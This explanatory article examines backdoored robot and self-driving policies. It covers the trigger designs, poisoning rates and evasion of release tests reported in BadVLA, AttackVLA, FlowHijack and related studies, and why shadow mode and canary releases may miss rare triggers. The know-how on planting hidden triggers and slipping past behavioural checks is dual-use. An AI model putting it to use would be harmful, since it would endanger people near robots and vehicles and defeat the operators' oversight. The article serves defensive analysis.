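Early in 2026, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, he wanted to know why Waymo had not found it or dealt with it before the public complaints. If it was new, he asked how it got through validation. He also argued that a new fault would undermine safety claims based on accumulated mileage, because the vehicles had driven those miles with different software.

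Waymo's filing supports the second possibility for the fault it describes, and the dates support Koopman's point about mileage. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the faulty release, so none of those miles tested it. However, the August release may not account for every incident. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, and that count begins three months before the release. Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations Austin recorded that autumn.

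Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the vehicles safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. He called their safety performance around school buses "superior to human drivers" and said none of the incidents had involved a collision. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record of breaking school bus laws was "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers.

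These claims measure different things, since a vehicle can break the law at a school bus without hitting anyone. Comparing violations fairly would require the number per encounter for Waymo and for human drivers in the same places, which the district's figures don't provide. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles for passing its buses, compared with 24 for Waymo, but Waymo makes up only a small part of the traffic. Its police noted that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. A fleet meets far more buses than one person does, so its repeat citations are not directly comparable, but the comparison still reflects poorly on Waymo because all its vehicles share a driving policy.

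In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide the missing number, which is how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo also had to state how it first learned of each incident and what part remote assistance had played. Without public answers, neither Waymo's claim nor Koopman's estimate is strong enough to rely on.

### From a rare accident to a deliberate trigger

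A stopped school bus is easier to prepare for than most rare conditions. Engineers know what it looks like, and the law specifies how to respond. The buses return to the same streets every school day, and all 519 of Austin's carried cameras. The faulty behaviour still lasted for weeks.

An attacker could choose a trigger that has none of them and that nobody would have a reason to film or write a test for. Waymo's engineers found their fault while studying a rise in similar events, but a trigger that appears once or twice produces no such rise. Tesla corrected its software quickly because engineers reproduced the fault the same day, which would be much harder with a crash that depended on an unknown trigger.

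A backdoor that causes a serious crash could come to light faster than an accidental fault, because the crash starts an investigation immediately, although by then the harm has happened. A vehicle that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may attract no attention.

Neither recall is a confirmed case of deliberate data poisoning reaching a fleet through an update, and neither shows whether this has happened elsewhere. The poisoned policies described earlier all came from researchers' experiments. Even if there were no publicly confirmed cases, that would be only modestly reassuring, because a company has to suspect a trigger before it can confirm one.

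## How backdoored robot policies perform on ordinary tests

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, whereas engineers at Tesla and Waymo had to work out what set off their faults. The researchers can therefore test the same policy with and without the trigger. Many use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. The usual selection is 40 tasks in four suites of ten: LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10, which is drawn from a more complex set of tasks than the other three.

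### The same arm with and without a red mug

The simplest planted effect is a disrupted task, in which the arm fails without aiming for any particular wrong result. *BadVLA* (2025) tested this on OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, with three triggers: a block of pixels in the camera image, a red mug and a red stick. All of it took place in simulation. These are the average success rates over the four suites:

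| Trigger | Unmodified policy, no trigger | Unmodified policy, trigger present | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0% |
| Red mug | 97.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% |
| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 1.3% |

The second column shows that the mug on the table hardly affected the unmodified policy, so nearly all of the failures in the last column must come from the backdoor rather than from the mug getting in the way. The arm also starts normally and drifts off course over many steps. That would make the fault hard to see in the first plan of an attempt, which is the part that shadow mode can compare most fairly.

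*BadVLA* reports average attack success rates of 96.1% to 98.3%, but its formula also penalises any loss of clean performance:

attack success = (1 − B_t/U_t) × (B_c/U_c), up to a maximum of 100%.

B and U are the success rates of the backdoored and unmodified policies. t means the trigger is present, and c means it is absent. With the pixel block on LIBERO-10, the backdoored policy failed every triggered trial. It scored 98.2% rather than 100% only because its success rate without the trigger was 95.0%, compared with 96.7% for the unmodified policy.

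A second model, SpatialVLA, gave similar results on three tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. Its success rate fell to zero when the trigger was present. In tests without the trigger, the rate stayed at 70% on two tasks and fell from 80% to 70% on picking up a can. These percentages are all multiples of ten, so each may come from only ten trials, in which case the drop is one additional failure.

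A cruder method in the *BadVLA* experiments added training examples that paired the trigger with random movements. The resulting policy would fail any ordinary test, because its success rate without the trigger fell to zero on every suite.

### Why a small clean loss is hard to notice

Suppose an arm succeeds in 475 of 500 trials, or 95%. For n independent trials at a success rate of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

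1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here is 1.9 percentage points. But a release test compares two policies, and chance affects both results. With 500 trials each, the margin for the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.7 points. An incumbent that scores 95% and a candidate that scores 93% could therefore be equally good.

If a backdoor lowered a policy's clean success rate from 95% to 94%, engineers would need roughly 8,000 trials of each policy, with and without the backdoor, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Two robot arms that together make 960 attempts a shift would take about 17 shifts to complete both sets of trials.

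Small numbers of trials also make it hard to show that a backdoor doesn't reduce performance on ordinary tests. Every success rate in *BadVLA*'s main comparison is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests 60 trials per suite. With that many trials, the margin of error for the difference between a clean and a backdoored policy is about 7.8 percentage points, and the largest drop without the trigger was 5 points. Averaged over all 12 comparisons, the backdoored policies did 1.25 points worse, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The drop is therefore probably small, but it may not be zero.

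### One wrong action, or a whole errand

A backdoor can also make the robot perform a specific action. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on three models, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. One attack, TabVLA, makes the gripper open when the trigger appears, so the arm drops whatever it is holding. Its average success rate across the three models and four LIBERO suites was 88% with a red dot in the image as the trigger and 95% with an extra word in the instruction.

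*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes another attack, GoBA, in which the policy learns to associate an everyday object with a harmful but purposeful course of movement toward a different goal. The robot may not look broken, because it performs the wrong task competently.

Li and colleagues count their own attack, BackdoorVLA, as successful only if the arm responds to the trigger by reproducing the entire action sequence that the attacker chose. An arm is very unlikely to do this by accident, so the success rates are easier to interpret than those for attacks that disrupt a task.

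| Model | Clean performance (object and phrase) | Attack success: object and phrase | Attack success: object only | Attack success: phrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 87.6% | 75.4% | 50.4% | 86.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 61.0% | 51.6% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| π0-fast | 75.5% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |

(For π0-fast with both triggers, another table in *AttackVLA* gives 43.2%.)

In some settings the attack usually failed, which the averages don't show. On LIBERO-Goal, an object alone triggered the chosen sequence in only 5.3% of trials with OpenVLA and 2.2% with π0-fast. On LIBERO-10, even the combined trigger worked only 28% of the time across the three models. Li and colleagues attribute the LIBERO-10 result to the variety of that benchmark's tasks, which a small number of poisoned demonstrations could not cover.

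They also conclude that the backdoor preserves performance on ordinary tests, but their main results include no figures for unmodified policies. Their backdoored OpenVLA scored about ten points lower than the unmodified OpenVLA policies in *BadVLA*. The two groups may have trained the model differently, so the backdoor may not explain the gap. But if it caused even half the gap, 500 trials of each policy would probably reveal the difference.

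The missing baseline matters more for attacks that disrupt tasks. When Li and colleagues repeated the *BadVLA* attack, they counted every failed trial with the trigger present as a success for the attacker, which gave success rates close to 100%. But in their BackdoorVLA tests, SpatialVLA completed only 14–23% of LIBERO-10 tasks even without the trigger, so a 100% failure rate on that suite is much weaker evidence of the attack's effect than it seems. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for better evaluation.

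### Triggers that belong in the scene

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary scene states, such as an upside-down cup, as triggers for π0, a model that generates smooth, continuous movements. A tester might wonder about a strange block of pixels, but probably not about the cup. The planted response can look just as ordinary. In one version, the gripper goes slightly off course and closes beside the object, which looks like a normal missed grasp.

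| Suite | Unmodified policy | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Triggered trials that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8% | 96.0% | 91.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 98.8% | 73.1% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.8% | 97.8% | 100% |
| LIBERO-10 | 85.2% | 82.8% | 64.4% |

These figures are for that missed-grasp version, triggered by an object's state. An and colleagues don't give the number of trials, and a second table lists 100% for what appears to be the same LIBERO-Spatial test. As in *State Backdoor*, ordinary failures count as attack successes, and this policy fails 17% of LIBERO-10 trials without the trigger.

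Tests that varied the cup's orientation and location are more convincing. On LIBERO-Goal, the attack rate stayed near 10% when the cup was upright or on its side, and at or above 95% when the upside-down cup was moved to a different part of the scene. The policy had evidently learned to respond to the cup being upside down, not just to its presence. Engineers could therefore include many cups in their tests and still miss the backdoor if none were upside down.

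Backdoored policies may do slightly worse on ordinary tests than An and colleagues suggest. They trained six backdoored versions, and all six scored lower than the unmodified policy on LIBERO-10, by between 2.4 and 6.1 percentage points. With 500 trials per policy, the margin of error for a difference at this success rate would be about 4.4 points, and two of the six losses exceed it. All six comparisons use the same baseline, though, so the pattern could be misleading if that baseline scored high by chance. Longer or harder tasks still seem a good place to look for side effects.

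An and colleagues also adapted the *BadVLA* method to π0, where it performed poorly with these subtler triggers. With an object's state as the trigger, the attack rate was only 11% on LIBERO-Goal and 13% on LIBERO-Spatial. Clean success on LIBERO-10 fell from 85.2% to 74.7%, a loss large enough for ordinary testing to catch. Because *BadVLA* is a competing method, their adaptation may understate how well the original works.

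The trigger doesn't have to be visible to a camera. *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) uses a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot whose planner, a vision-language model, decides where it walks next. When the robot crosses a patch of small stones, the pattern of pressure on its feet activates the backdoor, and the planner directs the robot towards a blue cylinder that stands in for a person.

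Most of the evidence comes from an open-loop test of 240 samples, in which the planner made one decision per sample:

| Situation | Samples | Chose the person |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 80 | 1 (1.25%) |
| Irregular contact without the trigger, such as rubbing against a wall | 80 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Crossing the stones | 80 | 61 (76.25%) |

Zhang and colleagues also ran some closed-loop simulations, but only as demonstrations, and didn't use a physical robot. They give no results for an unmodified planner, so it isn't clear whether the single error in normal walking is related to the backdoor.

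The 76% figure also needs some caution. The dataset contained 124 triggered samples, and Zhang and colleagues repeated each of them six times to make 744 training examples. They describe the 80 triggered test samples as held out, but don't explain where they came from. If some of the 124 were reused for testing, the planner may have done well partly because it had been trained on the same samples.

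Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack rate would be higher in an actual walk because the planner makes several decisions while the robot is on the stones. That is plausible, but false activations would accumulate in the same way. If a planner chose the person in 1.25% of normal decisions, independently each time, it would do so at least once in about 72% of runs with 100 decisions. Operators would soon take a robot out of service if it kept walking towards people for no reason.

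### Policies trained in a world model

In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, the data supplier attacks by making small changes to the video frames that the customer feeds into the world model, without changing the model itself. The supplier needs detailed access to the model to compute those changes, which is realistic if the customer uses a public one.

The researchers got the full attack to work, but only in simple simulated tasks. In the main experiment, policies learned to reach a goal in a small space with one wall, and their training used altered versions of 5% of the starting states. Five policies poisoned this way did their normal task as well as five unpoisoned ones. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned policies' actions moved much closer to those the attacker had chosen. In the published example, the agent heads into a corner.

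They repeated the experiment with a second world model and two standard control tasks, again with five runs each:

| Task | Normal score: unpoisoned / poisoned | Distance from attacker's chosen action, trigger present: unpoisoned / poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 166 / 256 | 0.49 / 0.08 |
| Reaching for a target | 626 / 629 | 1.41 / 0.51 |

The poisoned policies didn't score worse on either task, although five runs are too few to tell whether the higher score in the first row reflects a real improvement. This version required poisoning 25% of the data, which the researchers call a very high rate.

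For robot arms, the evidence comes only from generated video. The researchers altered images of scenes with nine dangerous objects and checked 20 videos per object to see whether the arm mishandled it, for example by putting a bomb in a gift box. With a familiar camera angle and a specific instruction, the attack succeeded in an average of 4% of videos. An unfamiliar angle and a vague instruction raised this to 42%. Without an attack, the arm almost never mishandled the objects.

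No arm policy was trained on the world model's videos because they too often showed impossible grasps or objects appearing from nowhere. Many failed attacks also ruined the video entirely. A policy trained on such videos would probably do badly at its normal work, so the customer would have an obvious reason to reject it.

### From simulation to a real arm

Li and colleagues tested three of their attacks on a real Franka arm, a model common in research laboratories, with 200 trials in each evaluation. TabVLA worked in 20% of the real trials, compared with 94% of simulated trials on the same model with a visual trigger. With BackdoorVLA, the arm carried out the planted sequence, such as putting a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, in 50% of trials, about the same as in simulation.

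The backdoored policy succeeded in 60% of clean tests, with a margin of about 7 points. Without a figure for an unmodified policy on the same arm, we can't tell whether the backdoor lowered performance. Few operators would release a policy that fails four times in ten. The phone-packaging fleet had success rates above 93%, and we don't yet know whether the attack would work equally well on a policy of that quality.

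An and colleagues used a Franka arm for ten desktop and kitchen tasks, with ten demonstrations of each. They report that their backdoored policies performed well without the trigger and consistently failed with it. In one case, a white bag in the background made the arm miss an ink bottle. But they publish no success rates, so the results show that the effect can occur on a physical robot but little about how reliable it is.

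### How much of this applies to a fleet

The attackers in these experiments have very different powers.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | The training process | Not applicable |
| An and colleagues | The training process | 10% |
| Li and colleagues (BackdoorVLA) | Some demonstrations | 4% in the main tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | Some training examples | 4.6%, or 30% after rebalancing |
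| *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* | Frames in supplied recordings | 5% or 25% |

The first two assume an attacker who runs the training, so they matter mainly to an operator who adapts a model downloaded from someone else. BackdoorVLA is closer to the fleet's situation because its attack needed only poisoned demonstrations. However, Li and colleagues found that training for too long weakened the attack, and they chose how long to train each model partly by how well the attack worked, which an outside contributor couldn't do.

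An attacker can succeed by poisoning only a small share of the demonstrations. With 2% poisoned, BackdoorVLA still succeeded in 61% of triggered trials on OpenVLA. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task, so 2% is one demonstration per task. The phone-packaging run had 9,834 episodes, so 2% would be about 197, roughly what two of the 96 robots would contribute. One dishonest operator could plausibly supply that many.

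These experiments varied the percentage of poisoned data, but they did not change the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. It therefore isn't clear whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number. A larger fleet's data would be harder to poison if the attacker needs a fixed percentage, but the fleet's size would give little protection if a fixed number is enough.

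Selecting which episodes to train on can help or hurt the attacker. A fleet that trains only on successful episodes would discard a demonstration of a missed grasp, unless the attacker is the one marking the episodes. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* argues that dangerous demonstrations are trivial to find by inspection, which is fair if someone watches them. Watching the 9,834 episodes would take 164 hours at a minute each. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues increased the poisoned share from 4.6% to 30% by repeating the rare triggered examples and dropping about a third of the others. Operators have good reasons to give rare events extra weight in training, and they could unknowingly amplify an attack by doing so.

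Later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that average attack success was still between 91% and 98% after backdoored policies were retrained on different LIBERO suites. In tests by An and colleagues, 10,000 steps of clean training cut the attack success rate from 100% to 67.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 73.3% to 55.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, with no loss of clean performance. A fleet may do worse if it includes the poisoned episodes in every new round of training.

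None of these experiments involves a road vehicle. The closest evidence for driving is the traffic study described earlier, which poisoned 10–40% of its training data. The robot-arm experiments poisoned only 2–10%, and shares that low may not be enough to work in driving.

The arm results on clean performance may not carry over to vehicles either, because a loss too small to detect in 500 arm trials could be obvious on the road. Suppose a backdoor made a vehicle mishandle one more junction in every hundred, and the canary vehicles in the illustrative fleet cross one junction per mile. Their 42,000 miles would then include 420 extra mistakes, ten times as many as the hard-braking events they normally record. A backdoor in a driving policy would go unnoticed only if its side effects were far smaller than the arm experiments could measure.

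## Whether ordinary release tests can find a rare trigger

An operator who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has only the ordinary release gates, and a short argument suggests that these will fail:

1. The gates sample ordinary operation and known hazards.
2. The trigger is almost absent from both.
3. Without the trigger, the policy looks clean.
4. The gates judge the policy by its behaviour alone.

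A backdoored candidate therefore passes.

"Almost absent" and "looks clean" are matters of degree, so the argument can show only that the candidate will probably pass. The most important premise is that the trigger is almost absent from the release tests, because tests that include the trigger can expose the backdoor even if the other premises are true.

The claim about which conditions the gates sample is broadly right. Regression suites contain hazards that engineers know about, while shadow mode and the canary stages cover whatever the fleet encounters in those weeks. Operators can adjust the sample, but they have to guess which conditions are dangerous, and an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would guess. The main exception is a backdoor planted through fleet recordings used as training data. The trigger is normally somewhere in those recordings, but none of the gates described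 so far replays them all.

### One encounter in ten million miles

Suppose the illustrative fleet meets the trigger by chance once every 10 million miles on average. If encounters are independent and f is their average rate per mile, the chance of at least one encounter in m miles is 1 − e^(−fm).

| Stage | Miles | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on the whole fleet | 8.4 million | 0.84 | 57% |
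| Release to 1% | 42,000 | 0.0042 | 0.4% |
| Release to 10% | 420,000 | 0.042 | 4.1% |
| First week of full release | 4.2 million | 0.42 | 34% |

Shadow mode offers by far the best chance of encountering this trigger before the general release. A 95% chance of encountering it would take 30 million miles of driving. The whole fleet, running the update in shadow mode, would cover that distance in 50 days, while the 40 canary vehicles would need almost 14 years.

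Testers may miss a trigger even when the fleet encounters it. If reviewers watch a random tenth of the uploaded clips, the chance that they see a triggered one falls from 57% to about 8%, and they still have to recognise the problem. The candidate controls a canary vehicle, so the operator may learn about the backdoor from a crash. The trigger may also appear without any effect. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes robot backdoors that activate only when several conditions are met at once or that stay dormant while a physical trigger is in view.

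Real encounters also come in clusters. One van with a kayak may park on the same street every day, so the fleet passes it repeatedly or not at all. If encounters come in groups of ten, with one group per 100 million miles, the average frequency is the same, but the chance of encountering the trigger in shadow mode drops from 57% to 8%.

After general release, the fleet would encounter a trigger this common once every 17 days on average. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden would therefore prefer a much rarer trigger, ideally an object or arrangement that never occurs unless the attacker creates it. Vehicles would then have no chance of encountering the trigger at any stage until the attacker chose to create it. The attacker could wait until every vehicle had the update, so extending shadow mode from two weeks to ten wouldn't help.

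Waiting also has a drawback for the attacker. Someone who has only supplied recordings can't know whether the operator selected them for training, or whether the policy learned the backdoor. The obvious way to find out is to present the trigger to a vehicle, but that gives the operator a recording of it. A cautious attacker may therefore have to act without knowing whether the attack will work.

### The rule of three

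The rule of three is the usual way to interpret a test without failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is greater than 30.

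If the event has probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, which is about 3/n because −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

Suppose the candidate in the illustrative fleet drives all 462,000 miles of its two limited stages without an injury crash. The operator can then say with 95% confidence that the candidate's injury crash rate is no higher than one per 154,000 miles. That is a weak assurance when the usual rate is one per million miles. The figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. An operator who treated the limit as the candidate's actual rate would consider the candidate six and a half times as dangerous as the incumbent and would never release anything.

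For a backdoor, the difficulty is that the test limits only a product. Let f be the frequency of the trigger during the test and s the probability that the policy fails when the trigger appears. The rate of triggered failures is f × s, so a test with no such failures shows only that

f × s ≤ 3/n.

Suppose the fleet completes its 8.4 million miles in shadow mode, reviewers watch every clip without making a mistake, and they find no triggered failure. The product is then at most one per 2.8 million miles, which leaves these possibilities open:

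| How often the trigger appeared | Highest failure probability consistent with the test |
|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 miles | 0.04% |
| Once per 100,000 miles | 3.6% |
| Once per 10 million miles | 100% |
| Never | 100% |

The test gives strong evidence about common conditions but none about a trigger that never appeared, even one that makes the policy fail every time. The attacker can also change f after the release. If someone drives the van with the kayak in front of ten vehicles in one afternoon, the limit calculated from the earlier traffic no longer applies.

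To put an upper limit on s itself, engineers need trials that contain the trigger. Sixty independent trials with the trigger and no failures would show with 95% confidence that s is no more than 5%. A simulator could run these trials quickly if engineers knew what the trigger was.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the candidate has a backdoor with the once-in-10-million-miles trigger. If the candidate passes shadow mode with perfect review and then both limited stages, she should lower her estimate to about 0.04%. If only a random tenth of the clips are reviewed, she should lower it only to 0.09%. If only the attacker can present the trigger, her estimate should stay at 0.1%.

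### The miles needed to demonstrate safety

Even without an attacker, driving is a slow way to demonstrate safety. The best-known calculation comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, where Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to match human drivers. For a vehicle that never fails during the test, the required number of miles is

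n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer, because 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million.

A real vehicle will sometimes fail, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure its failure rate or to show that it was better than human drivers:

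| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The illustrative fleet would need 15 months and 52 years, respectively. Operators can therefore now reach the smallest of the fatality figures, but they cannot drive any single release far enough to reach the larger ones.

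*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's model and two others for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. This has little effect on the figures in the table, because the 275 million miles come from an exact binomial formula and the 11 billion miles correspond to about 99 expected deaths, enough for the Gaussian approximation to work reasonably well.

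Software updates are a more serious problem, as Koopman argued about Waymo's mileage. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a constant failure rate suits a vehicle that stays the same and operates in stable conditions, and that a redesign after a fatal failure could make the earlier data obsolete. If the illustrative fleet released a new policy every four weeks, it would go through about 16 versions in 275 million miles.

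Zhao and colleagues also show how much the required test mileage depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. They take a partial belief about safety and assume the most pessimistic distribution consistent with it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

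This helps against a backdoor only if the initial confidence comes from something the poisoned data couldn't influence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, and such a system might still stop the vehicle when the policy fails to brake. Confidence based on the policy's own simulation results would be misplaced, because the simulations also lacked the trigger.

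### Triggers that respond to the wrong object

There is good reason to doubt that the trigger will be almost absent from the tests, because an attacker can't easily make it both reliable and perfectly specific. A physical trigger has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats tolerance of small changes as a property of any backdoor meant to survive realistic conditions. A policy with that tolerance may also respond to things that merely resemble the trigger.

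There is some evidence that a backdoor can activate on inputs that don't exactly match its trigger. *BEAT* (2025), a study of agents that carry out household tasks in simulation, used a vase as the trigger. The backdoor also activated when only part of the vase was visible and when the scene contained several different-looking vases. These were selected examples, so they don't show how often this would happen. The four-legged robot's backdoor, described earlier, was also sometimes activated by contact that only resembled the trigger.

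Suppose vans with some other boat on the roof are 100 times as common as the van with the striped orange kayak, and one in ten of them also activates the backdoor. The illustrative fleet would then meet an activating scene 11 times in 10 million miles instead of once. It would meet about nine of these scenes in shadow mode, and its chance of meeting at least one during the two limited stages would rise from 4.5% to 40%.

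More specific triggers misfire less often. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this in language models that use software tools. With a one-word trigger, 0.8–1.2% of ordinary queries activated the backdoor, compared with 0.2–0.3% for two words and 0.1% for five. Even 0.1% would be far too high for a vehicle fleet. If a driving policy met one distinct scene per mile and misfired in 0.1% of them, the 1% canary would record 42 misfires in its week.

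The backdoor could misfire no more than about 1.5 times per million scenes if it were to have an even chance of getting through both limited stages without a misfire. The language-model experiment used 5,000 ordinary queries per configuration. Even with zero misfires in those queries, the true rate could have been as high as 600 per million by the rule of three. An experiment of that size can't show that a trigger misfires rarely enough to stay hidden in a fleet.

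Attackers may also struggle to make a trigger work reliably outdoors. Older experiments with object detectors, which find people and vehicles in camera images, support this objection. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), a T-shirt meant to hide its wearer from the detector worked less well at greater distances and angles, and heavy simulated rain partly hid the person wearing it. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), fixed patterns also became unreliable as the camera moved between one and five metres away and changed its angle, although using an ordinary basketball as the trigger largely avoided the problem.

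The range of a trigger matters a great deal for a vehicle. At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 22 metres to stop, so it would normally start braking before a trigger with a range of 10 metres had any effect.

But newer results weaken this objection. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports success rates close to 100% across ordinary changes in lighting, angle and distance, and about 5% lower at more extreme angles and longer distances. It also reports that the trigger worked from beyond the 10-metre limit of earlier work. These attacks still targeted detectors, and a missed detection in some video frames may not change what a driving policy does. Some attacks can therefore be expected to fail outdoors, but it would be unwise to rely on this as a safeguard.

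Nor does tolerance of distance and light have to mean tolerance of every other difference, as the tests with the upside-down cup showed.

Misfires could also make a backdoored policy behave differently from a clean one without the trigger. In most of the arm experiments, performance without the trigger fell too little for a release test to detect. But average performance can stay the same while behaviour changes in particular scenes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, calls inputs without the trigger "side-effect inputs" if a backdoored model's output on them differs from a clean model's. Shadow mode could record such differences if the incumbent were clean, but they would be among the thousands of harmless disagreements that any retraining produces.

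### What cryptography proves about backdoors

Simulation, shadow mode and canary stages judge a model only by its behaviour, without anyone examining the weights or the data. Against one kind of attacker, even better behavioural tests cannot be enough on their own. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

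The first of the paper's two main proofs uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects a software download. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof relies only on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who reads the model's weights might notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it.

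The second result applies when the examiner has the weights and the training data. The malicious trainer runs the standard algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof applies to a particular way of training simple networks with one hidden layer. This backdoor is also easier to copy, because anyone who sees a single input before and after the alteration can trigger it on other inputs.

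The signature result is a bigger problem for release testing than the mileage arithmetic, because a fleet might meet a van with a kayak by chance, but no feasible amount of driving or simulation would produce a valid signature that way. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary retraining leaves unchanged.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, however, the attacker is the trainer, who can write anything into the model or choose its random numbers. An attacker who only supplies field data can do neither, because the operator's own code does the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, since known statistical methods can find traces of it. Their trigger is also a precise change to a digital input, whereas a fleet attacker has to arrange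 a physical scene for the vehicle's cameras to record. The proofs are therefore most relevant to an operator that buys a trained model from someone else.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a contrasting result for attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned data. A training procedure that plants a backdoor this way has learned from labelled examples to distinguish triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

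Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a secret position in the list determined whether an input was a trigger. In the other, it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, which is very hard to learn. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the results were as follows, where 50% is what guessing would achieve:

| Secret rule | Backdoored model, new inputs | Defender's reconstruction, new inputs | Backdoored model, its own training inputs |
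|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

This is encouraging for a fleet operator, but it depends on having labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko says that obtaining them is the remaining barrier. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who both label the training inputs and tailor them to the secret rule, which someone staging scenes for a fleet might attempt.

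### Replaying the training data

The operator may already have examples of the trigger in its training data. Suppose engineers trained the candidate on 100,000 recordings and 1% of them contain the trigger. A random sample of 300 recordings would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. The fleet would have to drive 30 million miles to have the same chance of meeting a trigger that appears once every 10 million miles. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that needs to poison only 1% of a robot policy's training data. The attacker also tunes the trigger against the policy itself, so someone who can only contribute recordings might need to poison more of the data.

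Replaying these recordings is also a good way to activate the backdoor. In Kaneko's experiment, the models usually distinguished the triggers they had trained on from other training inputs, even when the secret rule was too hard for them to recognise new triggers. A policy may similarly respond to the exact scene in its training data but not to a simulated imitation of it. The experiment used text, though, and robot policies may memorise less.

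It is hard to decide what counts as a wrong response. If engineers compare the candidate's action with the recorded one, the candidate will appear to succeed on a poisoned recording, because it learned to copy that action. Setting aside some recordings for testing doesn't help, since they come from the same pool and have the same wrong labels.

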